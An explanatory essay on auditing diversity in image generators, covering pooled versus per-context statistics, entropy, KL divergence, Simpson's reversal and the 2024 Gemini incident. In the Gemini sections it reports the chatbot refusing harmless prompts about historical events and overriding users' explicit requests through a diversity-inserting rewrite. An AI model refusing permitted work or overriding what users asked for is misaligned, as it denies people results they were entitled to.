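# Diversity statistics pooled across prompts, and the failures they hide

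## What a distributional constraint is, and what happened with Gemini's pictures of people

An image generator is a program that turns a short written request, called a prompt, into a picture. The program has to fill in details the prompt leaves out. For example, the prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify a gender or skin tone, but the doctor in the picture will have both. Developers often want these details to vary, so that a user who asks for many doctors sees women as well as men. This is a distributional constraint, a requirement on the proportions of some attribute across many outputs rather than on any single output.

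A single picture can't meet or violate a distributional constraint. Suppose a developer wants about half of all generated doctors to be women. A picture of one doctor has a share of women of either 0% or 100%, but neither result is a mistake. A batch of four is also too small to judge, since a generator that is equally likely to produce a man or a woman will still produce four men in one of every sixteen batches on average. With 400 pictures, the same generator will land within about five percentage points of an even split nineteen times in twenty, so chance would not plausibly explain a share of 10% women. Researchers therefore work with large batches. For example, *GLEaN* (2026), which presents a way of showing image-generator bias to the general public, blends 1,000 or more images per prompt into one composite face.

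Developers started imposing such constraints because image generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures and tend to exaggerate the stereotypes in them. Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* cites a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced only white and almost only male figures, while "a person at social services" always produced figures who appeared to be people of colour. Brookings cites a Bloomberg analysis from the same year, in which Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, showed white men running companies and rarely showed women as doctors, lawyers or judges. According to Brookings, such criticism helped push developers towards techniques for producing more diverse results, but these techniques sometimes backfired.

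### Contexts, targets and two ways of counting

A developer who imposes a distributional constraint has to decide where it applies. A context is a prompt, or a set of prompts that call for the same answer, such as "a nurse" or "the Founding Fathers". The target is how the attribute should be distributed across outputs, either overall or in one context. It might be half women and half men, or their actual proportions among nurses in some country.

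An open prompt doesn't specify the attribute, as "a doctor" doesn't specify gender. A fixed prompt determines the attribute by what it names, usually a particular person or a historically uniform group. The Founding Fathers of the United States were white men, so an accurate picture of them shows only white men. The same prompt can be fixed for one attribute and open for another. "An American woman" fixes gender and leaves ethnicity open. "A pope" fixes gender, because the Catholic Church admits only men to the office, but an imaginary pope's appearance can vary much more.

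With a fixed prompt, however, a single picture can be enough to show an error. A picture of a woman among the Founding Fathers is wrong by itself, and more pictures only help to measure how often the error happens.

For open prompts, whether a model meets a distributional constraint depends on how its pictures are counted. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for 400 photorealistic pictures for each of four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable. Face-analysis software then classified the people in them as women or men. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

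| Context | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 3 | 397 | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 145 | 255 | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 32 | 368 | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 290 | 110 | 72.5% |
| All four together | 470 | 1,130 | 29.4% |

The bottom row is a pooled statistic, which the auditor computes after combining the outputs for all contexts. Each row above it gives a per-context statistic, the same figure computed for a single context. The pooled share is roughly seven men to three women, but none of the four prompts gives a ratio close to that. The prompt "a human being" gives a man 397 times out of 400, while "someone" gives mostly women.

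### Entropy and KL divergence

With two classes, a single percentage is enough. But the Monk skin tone scale, a common choice in audits, has ten tones, and ten percentages for every prompt are a lot to read. Auditors can summarize the distribution in one number, using a standard measure such as entropy or KL divergence.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If the classes have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then

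H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits, and a class with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. For two classes, entropy runs from 0, when every output falls into one class, to 1, when the outputs split evenly. The shares for "someone" are 0.725 and 0.275, so its entropy is 0.725 × 0.464 + 0.275 × 1.862, or 0.85 bits. The entropy for "a human being" is 0.06 bits, which means almost no spread. The pooled row has an entropy of 0.87 bits, higher than three of the four individual prompts.

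Entropy doesn't depend on what the right answer is. Swapping the women and the men in the "someone" row leaves the value at 0.85. A high value is good for "a doctor" if the target is an even split, but for "the Founding Fathers" it is a sign of a mistake.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) brings the target in. It measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when the two are equal. With p for the shares among the outputs and q for the shares in the target,

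D(p‖q) = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/q₂) + …

The divergence of "someone" from a target of half women and half men is 0.725 × log₂(0.725/0.5) + 0.275 × log₂(0.275/0.5), which is 0.389 − 0.237, or 0.15 bits. For "a human being" it is 0.94 bits. When the target is an even split between two classes, the divergence is 1 minus the entropy, so computing both adds no information. But if the target is uneven, the entropy no longer determines the divergence. If the target is 90% men and 10% women and the outputs split evenly, their entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible, while their divergence from the target is 0.74 bits, about five times that of "someone" from an even split.

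The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping outputs and target in the same example gives 0.53 bits. Fixed prompts cause a worse problem. When the target gives a class no share, a single output in that class makes the divergence infinite, so 1,000 pictures of the Founding Fathers get the same value whether one or 900 of them show a woman. For those prompts, the percentage of wrong pictures is more useful.

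### What Gemini's users asked for and received

Google added image generation, including pictures of people, to its Gemini chatbot (formerly Bard) at the start of February 2024. AFP's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024) reports that on 20 February an X user posted Gemini's results for the prompt "generate an image of a 1943 German soldier", which showed troops of various ethnic backgrounds. A colleague of Robertson's at The Verge tried a version of the prompt in the mobile app and got illustrations of what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

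Other examples followed within days. BBC's *Google to fix AI picture bot after 'woke' criticism* reports that a request for America's founding fathers produced women and people of colour, and the Associated Press describes one picture that showed a Black woman as a founding father. Quartz reported that a user who asked for an "image of a pope" got a female pope and a Black pope. When Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s, Gemini called its results "diverse", and some of the senators looked like Black or Native American women. The Senate had no female member until 1922, and she was white.

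The screenshots and the reporters' tests show that Gemini made these errors in ordinary use, but not how often. The Associated Press could not independently verify which prompts had led to the images that drew the most attention. When Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers on 21 February, Gemini returned groups of almost exclusively white men. That may have been ordinary variation between runs, or Google may already have changed something, since it announced the same day that it was working on the problem.

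Some of the anger concerned open prompts, where the evidence is weaker. A former Google employee posted results for requests such as "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman", which appeared to show overwhelmingly or exclusively people of colour, and complained that it was hard to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Women of colour live in both countries, so none of those pictures is wrong by itself. The complaint is about proportions, and a handful of pictures is too few to judge them. Robertson similarly distinguishes a request for a German soldier of 1943, for which all-white results make historical sense, from a request for "an American woman", which raises the question of how to represent a diverse population in a small batch of invented portraits.

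### The pause and Google's explanation

Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February. A day later Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a range of people. But someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. Google's tuning to show a range, he wrote, "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

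In the terms above, Google had applied a target meant for open prompts to fixed prompts as well. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar admission a few days later. He called the behaviour a well-intended feature that Google had applied "too bluntly" (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'*, 2024). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was harsher, writing in a letter to staff that it was "completely unacceptable, and we got it wrong" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

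Raghavan also said that over time the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts outright. The Associated Press found that Gemini declined to make images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square, and Robertson could not get it to draw an American president from the 1800s. Refusals complicate the measurement of proportions because a refused prompt yields no picture, so it drops out of the count unless the auditor records it separately.

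Google never specified what the "tuning" involved. The chatbot reworded each request and passed it to Imagen 2, a separate Google image model, which drew the pictures. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) attributes the problem to the rewording step, where a standing instruction probably asked for diversity whenever a picture would include a person. Its reporter tried prompts about people in medieval England in ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, and got historically accurate people. This suggests that the instructions caused the problem, rather than the image model, although it was one informal test and Google has not confirmed the explanation.

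The Gemini case shows a developer applying a distributional constraint without regard to context. An audit that checked only one overall diversity figure could have missed the resulting errors, such as the soldiers, but no public evidence shows that this happened. Google did not publish the metrics it had used, and Raghavan's post mentions none, so it is impossible to say whether the company had computed a pooled statistic, had tested only open prompts, or had measured very little before launch.

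On 26 February, Hassabis hoped to relaunch the feature within a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024), but Google did not announce its return until 28 August, six months later. Axios reported it that day in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google's *New in Gemini* introduced a new image model, Imagen 3, with pictures of people available at first only to paying subscribers and in English. The company cited "improved evaluation sets" and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. It again gave no figures, so outsiders could not check whether the new evaluation treated open and fixed prompts differently.

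In an outside audit of a later Google model, Balestri ran four prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana), using the version available in late January 2026. Women made up 86.5% of the pictures for "a human being", 99.0% for "a person", 89.8% for "an individual" and 99.5% for "someone". Software classed 95.9% of all 1,600 faces as white and none as Black. Balestri suggests that the surplus of women may be an over-correction from diversity tuning. The race figures count against that explanation, because tuning for a range of people would be unlikely to leave out Black faces altogether. The study is a single-author preprint, and its labels are a program's guesses from faces, with only two gender categories, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

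Even so, the gap between the two companies' models is probably too large for labelling errors to explain. The pooled figures also differ in how well they describe the individual prompts. Nano Banana's pooled share of women, 93.7%, is within about seven points of the share for each of the four prompts, so it describes all of them reasonably well. GPT Image 1.5's pooled share, 29.4%, is 43 points away from its share for the prompt "someone".

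## How a pooled figure can be right while particular prompts are wrong

A pooled share is a weighted average of the per-context shares. The weights are the prompt mix, which is the share of each context in the set of prompts that the auditor pools. If context 1 has weight w₁ and its share of women misses the target by e₁ percentage points, and so on for the other contexts, then

error in the pooled share = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

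This sum can be close to zero even when some of the errors are large. Errors in opposite directions may offset each other (cancellation), or a large error may have a very small weight (dilution). Every error may also come out as zero because the auditor used the wrong target for some contexts. When someone compares two versions of a model, the weights may have changed between the two tests.

### Cancellation

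Suppose a developer wants half the people in a model's pictures to be women, whatever the occupation, and generates the same number of pictures for each of four prompts.

| Context | Share of women | Error (points) | KL divergence from target (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a nurse" | 95% | +45 | 0.71 |
| "a teacher" | 75% | +25 | 0.19 |
| "an engineer" | 25% | −25 | 0.19 |
| "a CEO" | 5% | −45 | 0.71 |
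| All four together | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The pooled share exactly matches the 50% target, but each of the four prompts misses that target by at least 25 percentage points. Drawing more pictures doesn't reveal these misses, because a bigger sample only makes the estimate of the pooled share more precise.

Gender stereotypes are especially likely to cancel out in a pooled figure, because they push some occupations towards women and others towards men. If an auditor includes as many stereotypically female jobs as male ones, the pooled share is more likely to look balanced.

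In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for more than 1.5 million short profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. Compared with US labour statistics, the models produced too many men among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians, and too many women among engineers and software developers. Google's Gemini 2.5 made 78% of its engineers women, against 15% in the real workforce. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, so the average share of women across the occupations was only modestly above the real one.

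Cancellation also makes a pooled change of about zero hard to interpret. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026) tests programs that predict what kind of remark comes next in a conversation, and measures the effect of including other remarks from the same conversation in the training data. Some remarks are the same kind of act as the one before, and others are a different kind. Performance on these two groups moved in opposite directions in every collection of dialogues, while the overall change for a simple word-based classifier was negative in two collections and positive in another. For Qwen, one of the language models in the study, overall accuracy barely changed on one collection. Neither group had moved in that case, but two large changes that cancelled would have given the same overall result.

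### Pooled divergence and mutual information

KL divergence makes it possible to calculate how much of the error disappears in pooling. Write w(c) for the weight of context c, p(a|c) for the share of its outputs in class a, p(a) for the pooled share of that class, and q(a) for its share in the target. For now, every context has the same target. Then for any class in any context,

log₂[p(a|c)/q(a)] = log₂[p(a|c)/p(a)] + log₂[p(a)/q(a)]

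because p(a) drops out when the two logarithms on the right are combined into one.

Now multiply everything by w(c)p(a|c) and add up over all the classes and contexts. The left-hand side becomes the average of the per-context divergences from the target. The first term on the right becomes the average divergence of the individual contexts from the pool. This is the mutual information between context and attribute, which measures how much knowing the context tells you about the attribute. It is zero when every context has the same distribution. In the last term, the logarithm doesn't depend on the context, so adding up w(c)p(a|c) over the contexts gives p(a), and the term becomes the divergence of the pool from the target. The result is

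average per-context divergence = pooled divergence + mutual information

This standard result is called the "golden formula" in *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (2026) and the "compensation identity" in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026).

In the four-occupation example, the per-context divergences average 0.45 bits. The pooled divergence is zero, so all 0.45 bits are mutual information. Subtracting the contexts' average entropy of 0.55 bits from the pool's entropy of 1 bit also gives 0.45 bits.

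Mutual information can't be negative, so the pooled divergence is never larger than the average per-context divergence. A large pooled divergence therefore means that at least some contexts are far from the target, but contexts can still be far from it when the pooled divergence is small.

It also follows that no single target can bring the average per-context divergence below the mutual information. The average is lowest when the target is the pooled distribution itself. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) gives this inequality alongside the golden formula, which it credits to a textbook by Csiszár and Körner. If a model's contexts differ a lot from one another, a developer who wants them all to meet one target has to change the model, because changing the target can't eliminate the divergence.

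The size of the missing part varies a great deal between real models. Balestri's four near-synonyms for "a person" provide a comparison, again with a target of half women and half men:

| Model | Pooled divergence | Mutual information | Average per-context divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Nano Banana | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

A pooled check works best on a model that is skewed in the same direction on every prompt. Nano Banana is further from an even split than GPT Image 1.5, but its skew is in the same direction for all four prompts, so the pooled divergence captures more than nine-tenths of the total. For GPT Image 1.5, it captures less than a third.

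### Dilution

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts with one picture each. For 990 of them, the target is for white people to appear a quarter of the time, and the model meets it. The other ten name historical groups whose members were all white, but the model still shows white people only a quarter of the time. On average, it gets 7.5 of these ten pictures wrong.

A correct model would produce 247.5 pictures of white people from the 990 ordinary prompts and ten from the historical ones, for a pooled share of 25.75%. The faulty model's expected share is 25%. The difference is 0.75 percentage points, while the standard error of the pooled share, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is

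√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014, or about 1.4 points

So chance alone will often move the pooled share by more than the whole failure does.

In principle, a larger sample would help, since about 13,300 pictures with the same mix of prompts would make the difference twice the standard error. But the developer would also have to know the correct pooled share to within a fraction of a percentage point, and a target such as "about a quarter" isn't that precise. It's much easier to look at the ten historical pictures separately. If each has a one-in-four chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about one in a million, so the existing test almost certainly includes at least one wrong picture.

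An auditor who calculates a statistic for each context and then averages the results can also miss failures in particular contexts. Van der Linden and colleagues measured the entropy of race in each occupation, using four groups, so the maximum was 2 bits. Gemini's average was 1.26 bits, close to the 1.32 bits in the labour statistics. But 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96.0% of its cooks were Hispanic. With 41 occupations, a drop from 2 bits to zero in one of them would lower the average by only 0.05 bits.

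The close match in entropy also doesn't mean that Gemini got the proportions right, because entropy is calculated without reference to the target. The same audit estimates that in an occupation with a typical share of white workers, Gemini's share was 44 percentage points too low.

### One target for every prompt

Only pooling hides cancellation and dilution, so an auditor who prints a row for every prompt will see both. But that table will still be misleading if the target is wrong for some of the prompts.

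Suppose the auditor applies a target of half women to three open prompts and to "the Founding Fathers". Model A produces half women for all four. Model B produces half women for the open prompts and only men for the Founding Fathers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | 50% women | 50% women |
| "a lawyer" | 50% women | 50% women |
| "a chef" | 50% women | 50% women |
| "the Founding Fathers" | 50% women | 0% women |
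| Pooled share of women | 50% | 37.5% |
| Pooled divergence (bits) | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Average per-context divergence (bits) | 0 | 0.25 |

Model A gets a perfect score on every summary measure, although half of the figures it draws as Founding Fathers are women. Model B makes no mistakes but scores worse on every measure. Its mutual information is above zero because its outputs correctly differ between prompts. Mutual information measures how much the outputs differ, but someone has to judge from the prompts whether they should differ.

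The Gemini incident was a failure of this kind, if Raghavan's account of the tuning is right. He gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request that Gemini should follow exactly. Suppose a model shows a white veterinarian in only a quarter of its pictures for that prompt, and the auditor's target for every prompt is a range of people in which a quarter are white. The prompt then passes, whether the auditor checks the pooled figure or the prompt's own row. Gemini may not have matched a uniform target so closely, but the behaviour that caused the trouble would have improved its score against one. The auditor would count the other three quarters of the pictures as errors only with a context-specific target that requires a white veterinarian every time.

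The identity for KL divergence can be extended to such targets. Let q(a|c) be the target share of class a in context c. The more general version comes from the chain rule, which splits the divergence between two joint distributions into the divergence for one variable plus the average divergence for the other given the first. *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (2018) notes that KL divergence obeys a chain rule, as entropy and mutual information do.

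Here the two variables are the context and the attribute. One joint distribution describes the outputs, with probabilities w(c)p(a|c), and the other describes the target, with probabilities w(c)q(a|c). The auditor can split the divergence between them in either order:

1. Context first. The contexts have the same weights in both distributions, so they contribute nothing. What remains is the average divergence of each context from its own target.
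2. Attribute first. This gives the divergence of the pooled outputs from the pooled target, plus a second part. For each class, that part compares the contexts its outputs came from with the contexts they would have come from on target.

Both orders split the same quantity, so the results must be equal:

average divergence of each context from its own target = pooled divergence + average divergence in where each class came from

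*Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) uses the same technique, applying the chain rule in two orders, to prove the compensation identity. When all contexts share one target, the last term is again the mutual information.

For example, suppose the target is 90% women for "a nurse" and 10% women for "a mechanic", with equal weights, and the model produces half women for both. The pooled target and the pooled outputs are both half women, so the pooled divergence is zero. The mutual information in the outputs is also zero, because the two prompts give identical results. But each prompt's outputs diverge from their own target by 0.74 bits. The last term in the general version accounts for all of this divergence. Half of the pictures of women come from "a nurse", but if the model matched its targets, nine in ten would. Half of the pictures of men also come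 from "a nurse", when only one in ten should.

The general version still requires a choice of targets, and it doesn't remove the problem of infinite divergence for fixed prompts.

### A changed prompt mix

The remaining mechanism affects comparisons. A developer tests two versions of a model and records how often each gives a correct picture, judged against a target that suits each prompt. The second test happens to contain far fewer historical prompts.

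| | Ordinary prompts | Historical prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 450 of 500 (90%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) |
| Version 2 | 792 of 900 (88%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 822 of 1,000 (82.2%) |

Version 2 scores lower than version 1 on both kinds of prompt, but its overall score is 17.2 points higher. This is a Simpson's reversal, where the pooled comparison contradicts the comparison within every group. It happens because historical prompts are harder for both versions, and version 2 was tested on only a fifth as many of them.

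The remedy is to standardise, by calculating what each version would score on the same mix of prompts. With equal numbers of ordinary and historical prompts, version 1 scores 65% and version 2 scores 59%. With nine ordinary prompts for every historical one, they score 85% and 82.2%. Version 1 scores higher on any fixed mix because it scores higher on both kinds of prompt, and averaging with the same weights preserves that order.

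The margin still depends on the mix of prompts, and so does the winner if neither version is better on every kind of prompt. For example, a third version that gets 95% of ordinary prompts right and 35% of historical ones would tie with version 1 on an equal mix, beat it by four points when nine-tenths of the prompts are ordinary, and lose by four points when nine-tenths are historical. Anyone who publishes a standardised score should therefore publish the weights too.

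Refusals can change the mix even when the list of prompts stays the same. If version 1 started refusing four in five historical prompts, it would produce only 100 historical pictures, about 40 of them correct. Its score over the pictures it produced would rise from 65% to 81.7% (490 out of 600), even though no picture had improved. An auditor can guard against this by fixing the weights before running the test.

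If users really ask for historical scenes less often than they used to, a larger share of the pictures they get will be correct. The unstandardised score reflects that change, but it can't show whether the model has improved.

Standardising solves only the problem of a changed mix. Errors can still cancel under fixed weights, as they did in the example of the four occupations, which were weighted equally. Different weights would have upset that balance, but other errors could cancel under them. A rare context stays just as rare when the mix is fixed, so its failures are still diluted. And if the target is wrong for some contexts, every row can look right, in which case any weighted average of the rows will too.

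### The Berkeley admissions study

The classic example of a reversal is in Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), which covers 12,763 applications to graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. If it had admitted men and women at the same overall rate, it would have admitted 277 more women.

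Individual departments made the admissions decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible for the gap. Of the 85 departments with usable data, only four showed a statistically significant bias against women, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six showed a significant bias against men, with a shortfall of 64 men. The gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Bickel and colleagues calculated that if each department had admitted women at its own overall rate, Berkeley would have admitted 1,433 women. It actually admitted 1,493, or 60 more.

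They also invented two departments to show that pooling can create a gap that neither department has. "Machismatics" admits half of its 400 male applicants and half of its 200 female applicants. "Social warfare" admits a third of its 150 male applicants and a third of its 450 female applicants. Together, the two departments admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women.

At Berkeley, the comparison between men and women changed direction after adjustment for where people applied, though this wasn't a perfect Simpson's reversal because some departments admitted men at a higher rate and others women. Whether this adjustment was right depends on the question. If the men and women applying to a given department were equally qualified, the adjusted comparison shows that admissions committees were not, on the whole, rejecting women unfairly. That doesn't mean women had equal opportunities, and Bickel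 and colleagues suspected that earlier schooling had steered women away from the mathematical subjects that were easier to enter. Similarly, an auditor who adjusts for the prompt mix learns how a model responds to given prompts, but not whether the developer chose the right prompts.

Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, compared admission rates across the six largest departments. The raw rates were 45% for men and 30% for women. Standardising both groups to the same mix of departments changed the rates to 39% for men and 43% for women.

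But the standardised rates are averages too. The largest department admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male ones, and that difference accounts for nearly all of the four-point gap. Women did slightly better in three of the other five departments and slightly worse in two, and those differences almost cancel. Someone who read only the standardised rates might think that women had a modest advantage in every department.

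Bickel and colleagues recognized that even their corrected total could hide bias in individual departments. They pointed out that if one hypothetical department, machismatics, admitted 50 women too few and another, social warfare, admitted 50 too many, the two biases would cancel and the total would show none. They also warned of dilution, where a large bias in a small department would hardly affect any reasonable aggregate.

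### Gender training and the BBQ benchmark

A recent experiment on language models shows why the mechanism matters. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to avoid gender bias, then checked whether this affected other kinds of bias. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and adjusts it to favour the better one.

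Both the training and the test used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half of the questions are ambiguous. In one, some parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good preschool teacher. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. The other half are disambiguated, meaning that the text contains enough information to answer them. The disambiguated version of the preschool question adds that the man had more experience and the woman had many bad reviews, so the correct answer is the man.

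With both kinds of question pooled, accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. These averages include two rows for gender, one of which consists of the questions used in training. Without those rows, the average gains are 13.0, 5.9 and 3.6 points, so most of the improvement extended to other attributes.

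The results for physical appearance look very different once the two kinds of question are separate:

| Change in accuracy on physical appearance (points) | Ambiguous | Disambiguated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |

After the training, all three models were more likely to pick a person when the text gave no grounds for it. Paraschou and colleagues report that the three losses are statistically significant. Llama also got significantly worse on ambiguous questions about disability and sexual orientation. The evidence for Qwen is weaker because its table for ambiguous questions contains errors, such as a p-value of 1.611, when p-values can't exceed 1.

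Overall accuracy rose after training because a large gain on the disambiguated questions outweighed a smaller loss on the ambiguous ones. Paraschou and colleagues describe their findings as an instance of Simpson's paradox, using the term for any relationship that reverses or disappears when the data are split. In the stricter sense, a Simpson's reversal would require the models to get worse on both kinds of question while appearing to improve overall. That is mathematically impossible here because the test used the same questions before and after training, half of each kind.

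If this were a reversal, standardising to a fixed mix of prompts would reveal the damage, but here the mix was already fixed and the pooled gain was real. Whether the training was worthwhile depends on how much a wrong guess about a stranger matters compared with failing to answer a question that has an answer, and choosing a different statistic can't settle that.

Before training, Mistral often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed, and training largely fixed this. The paper defines accuracy as correct answers divided by all questions, but the printed figures match the published counts only if the denominator excludes badly formatted replies. The mix of questions behind Mistral's scores therefore changed slightly between the two scores.

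Recalculating from those counts, with badly formatted replies treated as wrong instead of left out of the denominator, raises the pooled gain on physical appearance from 6.5 points to 11.0. Better formatting explains part of that larger gain. The loss on ambiguous questions shrinks from 11.0 points to 7.6, and the gain on disambiguated ones grows from 25.1 to 29.6. With either denominator, the pooled gain hides a loss on ambiguous questions.

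Splitting the questions by type wouldn't have been enough to find the problem, because average accuracy across the attributes still rose on ambiguous questions, by 2.8 points for Mistral and 3.7 for Llama. Pooling all the questions instead of averaging across attributes would have made the loss even harder to see. BBQ has 31,372 questions on the nine attributes, and only 788 of them are ambiguous questions about physical appearance. Llama's loss of 14.3 points on those questions lowers its accuracy over the whole set by less than 0.4 points.

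## Setting a target for each kind of prompt

An auditor who checks every prompt separately still has to choose a target for each one, and should do so before generating any pictures. An auditor who looks at the results first can usually find a target that the results meet. If 30% of the surgeons in a generator's pictures are women, the generator misses a target of half, but it may be close to the actual share in some country's hospitals.

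Margaret Mitchell founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before the company fired her. In Time in 2024, she argued that developers should work out in advance how people will use a model, including whether a request calls for a historical picture or a diverse one. She wrote that Gemini's developers seemed to have skipped this step. Her advice is sound even if she was wrong about Google's process, which she was guessing at from Gemini's outputs.

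The table below sorts contexts by the target they call for.

| Kind of context | Example | Possible targets | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | "a doctor" | Even split, present-day statistics or a minimum of variety | A share far from the target |
| Population with a known mixture | "an American nurse in 2020" | The recorded share | A share far from the record |
| Historically uniform group | "the Founding Fathers" | One class only | Any picture outside that class |
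| Named individual | "George Washington" | That person's appearance | Any picture of someone else |
| User states the attribute | "a Black teacher" | The stated attribute | Any picture without it |

Since a prompt can settle one attribute and leave another open, the auditor needs a separate target for each attribute.

### Open prompts

The simplest target for an open prompt is an even split across groups. *Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defends this target for what it calls subjective queries, such as a request for a portrait of someone likely to shoplift. Even if one group has a higher recorded crime rate, that doesn't make any particular member a shoplifter, so the paper argues that a model should spread its answers evenly. For objective queries, such as which group has the highest crime rate, it argues that the model should give the correct answer every time.

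They also prove that no model can fully achieve both aims on the same question. If there are two possible answers and a model gives the correct one 90% of the time, the entropy of its answers is about 0.47 bits, and at 100% it is zero. The auditor therefore has to decide which aim applies to each prompt.

The target for an even split also depends on the number of categories. Huang and colleagues use four racial groups, so their target for white people is 25%. FairFace, a common face-analysis program, uses seven, which would lower that target to 14%.

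Present-day statistics avoid that problem, because the target for a group doesn't depend on how many other groups there are. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses US Census data as the target for prompts that mention a surname, a place or an occupation. The main objection is that a model can meet this target by reproducing existing inequalities. The models in the study did relatively well on "software developer" because they drew few Black or Hispanic people, and few Black or Hispanic people work in the field.

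But a census target can also require more diversity than an even split. Some surnames and places in the study have a Black share above 40%, compared with 25% under an even split among four groups. The models made their largest errors on these prompts. Google's Imagen 4 Fast fell short of the census Black share on every prompt where that share was above 5%.

The auditor also has to choose a population, since a doctor could be from anywhere. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) leaves the choice to the user, who can ask for an even split, the statistics for a region or some other mixture. A language model then rewrites the prompt into versions such as "a doctor with dark skin", and an image generator produces pictures in the chosen proportions. If the user asks for neutral results, the system defaults to an even split. So the developer still has to choose a target for people who don't want to set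 one.

Other developers require a minimum of variety rather than exact proportions. In its *Imagen 3* (2024) report, Google aims for variety "within the requirements of a user prompt". It measures the overall distributions of perceived age, gender and skin tone, as well as the percentage of prompts whose outputs are homogeneous.

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for covering each group somewhere in a set of pictures. Every picture gets a score for each group, and the reward is the sum of each group's best score in the set. A set of eight pictures with one clearly recognisable woman and seven men can therefore score as well as a set with four of each.

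That tolerance is useful when nobody can justify a precise figure. A user who asks for eight doctors gets some variety, and the developer doesn't have to claim that 50% or 38% is the right share of women. But a model can meet the requirement and still be heavily skewed.

### Populations with a known mixture

When a prompt names an occupation, a country and a period, there may be a recorded share of each group to compare the pictures with. Van der Linden and colleagues compared pictures of American workers with US labour statistics. The case for using the recorded share as the target is stronger here than for an open prompt, because the user has specified whom the pictures should represent.

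The choice of target can change the verdict. Suppose a model given the prompt "a surgeon in 1950s Britain" draws women in 120 of 400 pictures, or 30%. The present-day and historical shares in the table are invented.

| Target for women | Women expected in 400 pictures | Error (points) | KL divergence (bits) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split (50%) | 200 | −20 | 0.12 | Too few women |
| Present-day share (30%) | 120 | 0 | 0 | On target |
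| Share in the 1950s (2%) | 8 | +28 | 0.83 | Far too many women |

Moving the model towards an even split would increase its error against the historical target. The current model would pass a minimum-variety rule that required at least 10% of each gender, but a model that matched the 1950s exactly would fail it.

The present-day share is the hardest of the three targets to defend, because the prompt names a different period and the share doesn't reflect an ideal of equality either. It is easy to use by mistake, since current labour statistics are much easier to find than those for the 1950s. The historical share follows the prompt's wording most closely. Even with that target, a single picture of a woman isn't an error, because some surgeons in the invented record were women.

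### Uniform groups, named people and stated attributes

The hard part of setting a target for a historically uniform group is establishing that the group really was uniform. For the prompt "a US senator from the 1800s", every image should show a man, but not necessarily a white man, because Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, who were both Black, served in the Senate in the 1870s. An image of a Black senator can therefore be accurate, but a model that drew one half the time would be badly wrong.

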